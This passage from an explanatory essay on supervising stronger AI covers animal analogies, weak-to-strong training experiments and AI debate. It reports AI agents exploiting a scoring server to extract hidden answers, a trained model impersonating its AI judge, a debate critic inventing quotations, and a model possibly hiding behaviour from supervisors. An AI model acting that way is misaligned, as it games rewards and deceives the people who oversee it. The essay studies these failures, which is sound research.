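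The liquid therefore seems to act as a drug as well as a food. The experiment didn't measure whether the ants' colony did better or worse overall, so the ants may still benefit. Either way, the caterpillar doesn't have to judge how well the ants guard it, because an ant that stays close and attacks intruders does most of what the caterpillar needs.

Certain Central American acacias go further and make the ants that guard them dependent on their nectar. The ants live in the trees' hollow thorns and drive off plant-eating animals. Many other plants produce nectar containing sucrose, which ants digest with an enzyme called invertase. Martin Heil and colleagues reported in 2014 that acacia nectar contains a protein that disables this enzyme. Young worker ants can digest sucrose until they start drinking the nectar. After that, they depend on the acacia, whose nectar contains sugars that are already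 broken down.

A tree with no brain can thus limit where an ant feeds for the rest of its life. But it can't ensure that every ant in its thorns protects it, since another ant species lives in acacias and eats their food without defending them.

### Inherited drives as a simple supervisor

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller looks for a closer parallel inside each animal. He compares people trying to align a superintelligent AI to genes influencing the brain they help to build. Genes perceive nothing and change only over generations, while the brain can learn within seconds. Genes can't specify the right action for every situation, but they can produce circuits that make some things rewarding, such as food and warmth, and others unpleasant. The brain then works out how to get the rewarding things and avoid the unpleasant ones.

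David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the process in 1991. They put artificial creatures in a world with food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that rated its situation as good or bad. The ratings trained the first network, but the creature's genes fixed the rating network for life. The world itself gave no rewards, so a creature with bad inherited ratings might get better and better at running towards predators.

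Over many generations, creatures whose ratings were more useful left more descendants. Populations that could both learn and evolve survived better than those that could do only one. But when Ackley and Littman let a successful population run far beyond the usual time limit, it died out.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks real brains work in a broadly similar way. In his account, one part of the brain, including the cortex, does most of the learning. Another part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate reactions and the rewards that guide learning. These innate circuits can be crude. For example, a mouse has one that makes it run when a dark shape grows larger overhead, as a diving bird of prey would, and this circuit can work without any general understanding of birds.

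An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) shows how such a drive can change the way an animal acts on what it has already learned. Rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, though they had never tasted salt while they needed it. A simple bodily signal had changed the lever's value to the rats, although such a signal could not have carried information about what the lever meant.

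This is a better precedent for shaping than a baby's cry, because inherited drives guide much of what an animal learns throughout its life. But evolution produced drives that work only after an enormous number of failures. Miller himself stresses that living animals descend from the few whose drives suited their conditions, and that people won't have hundreds of millions of years to get AI right. Byrnes replies that evolution solves both easy and hard problems by trial and error, so the number of failures doesn't show how hard the task would be for an engineer. That seems right, but it means evolution's success is little evidence that engineers will succeed. Byrnes, who works on designing such rewards for AI, accepts that there may be no good solution.

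Inherited drives also misfire when conditions change. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like a very large female. A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo chick is making a similar mistake. More capable learners can also satisfy a drive without its usual result, or weaken the drive itself. People use contraception to have sex without having children, and can now take drugs such as semaglutide to reduce their appetite. An AI system that could change its own software might have many more opportunities to do this.

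Miller points out that animals have many separate, often conflicting drives, and he doubts that a single master goal would align an AI. If he is right, a maternal instinct alone probably wouldn't be enough either.

### The canine model

The economist Tyler Cowen is more optimistic. In *The canine model of AGI*, he notes that dogs have got people to pay for their food, surgery and even clothes by being likeable, without any plan to get rid of their owners. Friendly dogs did well because people fed them and helped them breed. Cowen suggests that chatbots could follow a similar path. The ones people like most would spread through recommendations and marketing, and both people and chatbots would gain. He asks why debates about AI so often assume that humans and AI would gain nothing from trading with each other.

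Cowen has a point. People already choose between AI systems, and companies have commercial reasons to drop the ones customers dislike. Selection by people can also change animals quickly, as the Siberian foxes showed. And if an AI system gains more by working with people than by fighting them, it could get along with them even without affection.

But dogs became friendly while people controlled much of their breeding and could kill the dangerous ones. Cowen himself says that people tended to put down the nastier dogs. Much more capable AI systems might not need people's approval to spread, and they would have reason to trade with people only while people had something they wanted. Choosing the most likeable chatbot is also a poor way to find the most accurate one, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update suggests.

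The comparison looks worse if people end up in the dog's place. Owners decide whether a dog can have puppies, and American animal shelters kill hundreds of thousands of dogs a year. Even a much-loved dog can suffer because of what people find appealing. Breeders have given pugs and French bulldogs flat, babyish faces that make it hard for many of them to breathe.

### Being cared for and being able to supervise

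Hinton doesn't expect people to stay in charge the way a supervisor would. In September 2026 he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that would be the way to get things done, according to Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). The following month he compared people trying to understand such an AI to rats trying to understand prime numbers, and said that if a far superior AI says something is true, people had better believe it, Teneriffa News reported in *Hinton auf Teneriffa* (2026).

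Similarly, a baby can get its mother's attention but can't tell whether she has chosen the right medicine. A good mother will hold her baby still for a vaccination while it screams. In such cases, the baby's protests can't be what makes her care for it well. Children's protection from bad parents comes mostly from relatives, doctors, social workers and courts, who understand enough to judge what the parents are doing.

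Hinton's proposal would also require some supervision at the start. Babies and cats can rely on a sensitivity that human adults already have, but developers would have to create a similar sensitivity in an AI system. They would then have to find out whether the system cares about people or has only learned to seem caring. They would need to do both before the system became too powerful for them to correct a mistake.

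## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

People who train an AI model can tell it far more than a crying baby can tell its mother, for instance by labelling thousands of answers as good or bad. But if the work is beyond them, some of the labels will be wrong, and the model may learn the mistakes. To study this problem before anyone has to depend on such labels, researchers have used a small AI model to provide the labels instead of people.

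### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that gave the method its name. The OpenAI team trained a small language model, the teacher, on questions with correct answers. The teacher then labelled new questions and got some wrong. The team trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well the student could have done with perfect labels. They called this copy's score the ceiling.

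To summarize the result, they used the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's score. In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that identified 56.6% of pictures correctly. The student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the teacher and the ceiling, a PGR of about 0.42. A student that copied its teacher exactly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

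A high PGR doesn't necessarily mean a good student. AlexNet also taught a less capable student with a ceiling of 63.7%. That student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because it had less to gain.

The main tests used language models from the GPT-4 family. Pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pre-training the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
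|---|---|
| 22 sets of questions about text, such as whether a review is positive | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers; up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The strong students nearly always did better than their weaker teachers. But they did worst at predicting preferences, which is the reward model's job in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

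### Why a student can beat its teacher

Training rewards the strong model for agreeing with the weaker model's labels, even where those labels are wrong. The strong model can still outperform the weaker one because it already has much of the ability it needs. For example, a language model trained on millions of reviews can distinguish praise from complaint, so the labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction people want.

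Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that this can happen in a simplified neural network. Pre-training narrows the student's search for the pattern that matters in a task, but doesn't identify the pattern exactly. The teacher's outputs are then enough for the student to learn the pattern, with fewer examples than the teacher needed.

It also helps if the teacher's errors are random. Suppose a teacher mislabels one review in five at random, and the student goes by the majority label in each group of similar reviews. With five reviews in a group, the majority is right about 94% of the time, and with 25 it is almost always right. A neural network gets a similar effect without counting votes, because it learns a pattern that fits most of the labels much more easily than it memorizes exceptions that follow no rule. When Burns and colleagues trained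 a student on labels with purely random errors, it became far more accurate than the labels.

In theory the benefit can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a simple type of network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the student's can fall to a hundredth.

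More labels don't always help, however. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a student no more capable than its teacher, with no head start from pre-training. The student could still beat the teacher, but often only with a moderate number of labels. With too few, it couldn't find the pattern, and with too many, it could also reproduce the teacher's errors. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage in real language models too.

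Burns and colleagues had seen something similar. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the text tasks, but the researchers could find the peak only by checking the student against the correct answers.

### Why consistent errors are harder to escape

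A teacher that mislabels every long review gives the student a second pattern to learn. Collecting more labels from this teacher won't help, because the new labels will contain the same mistake. Burns and colleagues tested this by taking correct labels and reversing those on the longest texts. The student learned these errors much faster than it learned a real teacher's errors, although both sets of labels were equally accurate overall.

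In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence saying what the teacher thought the answer was. The student could match the teacher's labels perfectly by reading that sentence, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The student still had the same abilities, but training had taught it to repeat the teacher's opinion, much as a sycophantic model repeats the user's.

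One partial remedy is to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. This is useful only if the student's answers are better than the labels. On the text tasks, it raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest teacher and the strongest student. It didn't help in every setting, and when the question included the teacher's opinion, the average PGR was still only about 0.05.

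A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful its labels will be. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. Most of the teachers' error in the first case takes a form that the student can't reproduce, whereas in the second the student learns the error and ends up less accurate than its teachers.

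Li and Cai also show that people can't always tell whether a student does better than its teacher without some true labels. They describe two situations in which the questions, the teachers' labels and the students' answers all look the same, but a particular teacher's student does better than the teacher in one and worse in the other. The number of true labels needed to choose between teachers depends mainly on how many teachers there are, not on how complex the student is. Their proofs cover only students that learn in a fairly simple, linear way, but the practical advice seems sound. A supervisor who can get a small number of reliable answers should keep some of them for choosing among teachers rather than use them all for training.

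### Pre-training and the limit set by the teacher

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the student has to know beforehand. In its mathematical model, a student without pre-training can't learn a hard task even from true labels, because random variation between examples hides the pattern. Pre-training solves this if it brings the student close enough to the right answer to learn the rest from the labels.

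The teacher's bias then limits how close to the truth the student is guaranteed to get. After long training, the bound on the student's error includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ is the most that the teacher's consistent errors can distort a training step and μ measures how strongly the task pulls the student towards the truth. Halving φ cuts this term to a quarter, but training on more labels doesn't reduce it. Because this is an upper bound, a particular student might do better. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different setup, where the student largely filters out the teacher's scattered errors but the teacher's blind spots limit the student's performance.

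Yao and colleagues also tested the role of pre-training on real language models, using copies the developers saved during pre-training. They used 154 copies of Pythia, which has 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and 317 of OLMo, which has 7 billion. They trained each copy on labels from a teacher with about 1 billion parameters, then tested how well it predicted which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless.

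The earliest copies, including about the first 15 from Pythia, were no more accurate than the teacher. Later copies were more accurate, but their accuracy then levelled off. Yao and colleagues attribute this to errors in the teacher's labels, which fits their theory, but some of it may be because the models themselves were improving more slowly by then.

The researchers could predict fairly well which copies would succeed by testing how easily a simple classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity, but that test also requires true labels.

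These results support the idea that weak labels mostly draw out what a model already knows. Pre-training isn't always essential, since Zeinalpour and Najafi's student succeeded without it, and Yao and colleagues accept that such exceptions exist. But for language models on hard tasks, success usually seems to depend on it.

### Claude agents look for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, tested whether AI agents could improve weak-to-strong training. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97.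 The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Many of the agents' methods used the student's knowledge to decide which labels to distrust. One collected the student's answers before any training, varying the wording of the question and the order of the two answer options. It then estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong and adjusted the labels accordingly, reaching a PGR of 0.78. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched the student's sense of which texts were alike, and reached 0.75.

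The agents never saw the true labels, but a server compared each set of predictions they submitted with those labels and returned the PGR. They could submit as often as they liked, so they could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. People supervising an AI on work they can't judge would have no such score. The result shows that much better methods exist for these two models, but not that anyone could have identified them without using the true labels.

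The agents also exploited the score. If an agent changes a single yes-or-no prediction and the PGR goes up, the new answer must be right. Agents used this to get the true labels for the examples they were least sure about. The server's scores revealed the answers, as people's nods did when Clever Hans reached the right number.

On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On programming problems, where the student was supposed to judge whether code was correct, agents ran the code instead. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

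Anthropic disqualified the entries that cheated, and other tests suggest that the best method also works on new kinds of task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second method the researchers tested this way reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming.

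The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but according to the research report it was the one with a PGR of 0.78, which was not the highest, so the best method remains untested at that scale.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They tried only a very simple way of eliciting them and think a better one might have worked. That is plausible, but it also shows a weakness in the approach. Correcting the teacher with the student's knowledge requires a reliable way to elicit that knowledge, and what works on a small model may not work on a large one.

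### When people's preferences differ from the training data

Most of these experiments test the student on the same kind of material it trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), Le, Cao and colleagues instead trained reward models on one collection of human preferences and tested them on others. They used three collections about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differed in their questions, answer styles and how people had rated the answers. The teachers had 1 to 2 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

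Students came within 1.0 percentage point of the ceiling on average when tested on the collection they had trained on, but fell 6.4 points short on other collections. Someone who tested only on the same collection would have thought the labels were nearly as good as perfect ones.

The title makes the result sound worse than it is, though. With the simplest training method, the student still beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 tests on an unfamiliar collection, by up to 5.8 points. Le and colleagues estimate that weak labels account for only about 1.2 points of the 6.4-point shortfall. A student trained on true labels would still have fallen about 5.2 points short, because what people preferred in one collection was an imperfect guide to what they preferred in another.

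PGR can mislead when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling, because the denominator is then tiny. In some of the study's tests, this pushed PGR above 10 or below −10. Gains and losses in percentage points are more informative in such cases.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one collection damages general knowledge the student had from pre-training. They therefore penalized changes to how the student represents answers internally. The penalty nearly eliminated the extra loss from weak labels on unfamiliar collections, though one student still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on one of them. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead tries to learn which of the teacher's labels to trust, because confidently wrong labels can ruin training when the material changes.

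### How the rats compare

APOPO's tuberculosis rats were also trained on labels that were often wrong, which came from the clinics' microscopy. Nobody can calculate a PGR for the rats, because nobody trained a comparison group on the results of a much better test. But the average rat in Mahoney and colleagues' 2012 study had slightly lower balanced accuracy than microscopy, so its PGR would have been a little below zero for any ceiling above microscopy's accuracy. The evidence from the rats that a student can beat its teacher is therefore weaker than it first seems.

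For both the rats and the language models, training relied on an ability they already had. The rats only had to learn from the banana which smell mattered. Training a far more able AI would probably also rely on existing abilities, since by definition it has abilities its supervisors lack. Those abilities may be harder to draw out, though. The language models Burns and colleagues used had read a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, whereas no human writing demonstrates a superhuman skill. Their picture test partly answers this worry, since the students in that test had learned from unlabelled pictures and still recovered around half of the gap.

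**Nearly all the errors in the rats' labels were missed cases, so a rat seldom got food for a wrong answer.** The teachers in the AI experiments could be wrong in either direction. People judging a more able AI will sometimes be in the rat trainers' position. For example, a programmer who makes a program crash has found a real fault, but failing to make it crash is much weaker evidence that the program works. It would make sense to rely mainly on the labels people can show are right. That won't work for questions where neither approval nor disapproval is reliable, such as whether a long research plan is wise.

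One-sided errors can still be consistent, and the rats in Reither and colleagues' study did worst on the patients microscopy had missed. Burns and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained models only on easy, correctly labeled chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On text tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on harder ones too, so a supervisor who can label only the easy cases can't assume a model will do well or badly on the hard ones.

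**A better test could later confirm what the rats had found.** In the AI experiments, the researchers had the true answers from the start. People supervising a far more able AI could get true answers for only some of its work, by running an experiment it proposes or waiting to see whether its forecast comes true. Even a small random sample of such checks would give them the few true labels that Li and Cai's results suggest are needed. But some decisions cause harm before anyone can check them, and others can never be checked conclusively.

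**The rats also had no reason to deceive anyone.** They worked for banana and had no interest in what the clinic believed about a patient. Burns and colleagues say their plan likewise assumes that a model fresh from pre-training has no long-term goals and isn't hiding anything. If that is wrong, the student could give the answers people want where they can check and different ones elsewhere, and people couldn't tell from the labels.

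An honest model could still cause trouble, because it may be very good at predicting what people will say. A rat knows nothing about how a technician makes mistakes. Large language models were surprisingly bad at copying the errors of small ones, and larger students copied them less. But a model that has read much of what people have written may find human errors easy to predict, and could then learn to say what its supervisors would have said. That would bring it closer to the test in which the question included the teacher's opinion. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic and suggest, as one check, having third-graders supervise the strongest models.

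## Letting two strong models argue before a weaker judge

A supervisor who labels a strong model's answers has to judge each one without help, but in debate a second strong model argues against the first. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model debate and a person judges. Only the winner earns the reward, so each model gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

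### Checking only the point in dispute

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The models have narrowed the disagreement to something easy to look up, so the traveller doesn't have to compare the two places in every respect.

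A judge can do much less work when an argument divides neatly into parts. Suppose two models disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The first gives a total, and the second disputes it. The first then gives a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second model identifies which. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one number is left, which the judge can look up. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023, without having to know the correct subtotals that the second model needs to find the errors.

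Irving and colleagues made this precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. They showed that a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE almost certainly includes problems that would take the judge far too long to solve alone.

In practice, models don't argue perfectly and judges make mistakes. Debate also assumes that convincing a judge of a lie is harder than refuting one, which only experiments can test. Irving and colleagues first tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a judge program that could see only six pixels of each picture. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits with random pixels, and 88.9% when two programs that disagreed about the digit took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

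### Early experiments with language models

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether a debate between two strong models could help a judge answer questions about a short story. The models had read the story, but the judge could see only the passages they quoted, and software marked which quotations were genuine. AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. These results are encouraging, though the debaters may have helped mainly by supplying text the judge lacked.

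Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see the whole problem. Judges usually did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, but they didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. Consultancy was also fairly easy to beat, because in the main version the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

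### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

In the example with the 1,024 numbers, the second model always knows which half contains the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what can happen when it doesn't. A dishonest debater can argue for a false claim in, say, 100 plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, without knowing which one. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the bad step. If only one step is wrong and the honest debater picks at random, it has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise the judge checks a correct step and sides with the dishonest debater.

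The judge can't solve this by believing any debater who says an argument has a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say that about a sound argument. Rejecting all long arguments would also rule out many true conclusions.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to point to a flaw. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and marks it as too high or too low, and the two models repeat the process on that smaller claim. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't identify which estimates are wrong, so it has no good challenge to make.

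The estimator can therefore express a general doubt by spreading it over all the steps. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is about 37% (0.99^100). But the same small doubts would also defeat a sound argument of that kind. The proof that an honest prover can win without far more computing power than its opponent therefore assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in the estimates. A conclusion with several independent lines of support may meet this condition, but one that rests on a long chain in which every step has to hold may not.

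### Human and AI judges of the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

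The researchers collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. In the main debate experiment, accuracy showed a statistically significant rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, in which a single model sometimes argued for the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

However, the debate group had more room to improve because its initial accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing. Even a debate that left people choosing at random would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 people and that 53 were right at the end, which is too few to be confident that they did better than chance. Debate did move more people towards the truth than away from it, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

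In another experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after, but the change was not significant. Carro and colleagues say the benefit seems to carry over, because this group finished with almost the same accuracy as the main debate group. But the data are compatible with a difference between the two groups of more than 13 points in either direction, so the benefit may or may not carry over.

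Combining several people's judgements looked more promising. When the researchers grouped judges and gave more confident people's votes more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61% of final judgements were right, but this rose to 75% when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A supervisor could accept those high-confidence judgements and examine the rest further, though they made up only about 28% of final judgements.

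The AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could have been chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right far more often than people, both before and after the debates, although the title makes people sound like the better judges. The two models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debaters had little to add.

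The researchers therefore also instructed AI judges to start from a true or false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its assigned viewpoint may have been following the first instruction.

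Panels of AI judges did better when the judges differed from one another. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers during discussion 16.5% of the time and wrong answers only 8.6% of the time. In panels of varied judges, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The varied judges had different invented personal backgrounds as well as different underlying models, so either could explain the benefit. Still, the result fits the magic-trick experiments, in which jays saw through tricks that fooled people.

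### When a critic helps the judge

Carro's debaters had to argue for whichever statement the researchers assigned. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model wrote and defended its own answer, and a critic was free to agree or disagree. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers without a critic, which was a fairer form of consultancy because the model never had to defend an answer it would not have given.

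The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge saw the whole problem and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averaged the two scores. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often judges had worked through the answer themselves.

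| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the answer, without a critic | Judge checked the answer, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
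| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might supply an input that made a program fail, which the judge could then work through. Judges in these pairs approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's objection without checking it.

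The researchers can't say which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs, and both conditions held in three and neither held in the other two. The pairs that benefited also contained the more capable models. The first gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, though it remained significant.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers left out the later rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A supervisor who wants to label answers could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

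The judges that benefited became about as accurate as their critics, so on these tasks a supervisor could have done roughly as well by accepting the critic's opinion. Nobody had trained these critics to win. Training them on the judge's verdicts would reward any argument that persuaded the judge, including a misleading one, and accepting their opinions would then be risky.

### Training models to win debates

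In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models this way. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge gives the rewards. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own and stayed unchanged throughout training.

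The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was right, and the answer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic, which earned the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the answer, it earned 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25. The researchers had the true answers, but in these two versions they used them only to measure progress.

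Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments impersonating the judge into its answers, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of cases. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less reliable. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

At its best, the model trained without a critic solved 72.6% of new problems, compared with 74.7% after debate training and 77.3% after training on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the ordinary AI judge and training on the true answers. The weak-to-strong experiments instead calculated the performance gap recovered from the weak supervisor's own score. By that measure, the model would have recovered about 0.76 of the gap with debate and 0.56 without.

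The two-point difference at the peak matters less than what happened afterwards. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy. The model trained without debate lost accuracy, and as in the weak-to-strong experiments, people without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training it.

This worked only after the researchers restrained the critic. In early runs, critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The researchers then penalized critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. Anyone would notice a critic that always wins, but they might need to know the correct answers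 to notice a less obvious imbalance.

Even with the limit, the critic didn't become honest. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward when the judge rejected them. Early in training it often conceded that an answer was right, but it rarely did by the end. It sometimes pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and sometimes quibbled about the problem's wording.

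The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the answer, and the judge often believed them. Software that marks genuine quotations, as in Khan's experiment, would stop this. Letting the first model reply to the critique kept the weakened judge more reliable than a single critique did, and both were better than no critic. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference, which agrees with the finding in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that one critique is usually enough.

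A critic can also identify the right verdict but fail to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it became accurate. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

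In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, debate training also raised accuracy, but the critic increasingly used spurious objections to exploit the judge. Debate training can therefore reduce reward hacking in some setups but also produce a new kind.

### Dogs that choose between two informants

In the guesser-knower task, which Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen first gave to chimpanzees in 1990, dogs have had to choose between two people who disagree about where food is hidden. The knower hides the food or watches someone else hide it, while a screen blocks the animal's view. The guesser can't see where it goes. The two people then point to different containers, and the animal chooses one. They keep swapping roles, so the animal can't reliably find the food by always following the same person.

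According to the Psychonomic Society's *#caninecog*, the chimpanzees did little better than chance at first and needed several hundred trials before they favoured the knower. By then they could have learned a rule such as ignoring whoever had left the room. Dogs did better at first. In a 2003 study by Cooper and colleagues, 14 of 15 followed the knower on the first trial. They then dropped to about chance, for reasons nobody has explained, and averaged 64% over six trials.

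In *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following* (2017), Catala, Mang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that dogs simply avoid people who cover their eyes or leave. A third person knelt between the guesser and the knower and hid the food. The guesser and the knower both looked down and to the same side, so that only the knower was facing the hiding place. In *Dogs do not demonstrate a human-like bias to defer to communicative cues* (2018), Johnston, Huang and Santos used a simpler arrangement, in which the guesser turned her back.

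In the table, 50% is chance. The figures for Maginnity and Grace's 2014 study come from Huber and Lonardo.

| What the guesser did while the food was hidden | Dogs | Choices that followed the knower | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the room | 16 | 73% | Maginnity and Grace |
| Covered her eyes | 16 | 64% | Maginnity and Grace |
| Looked at the ceiling | 12 | 62% | Maginnity and Grace |
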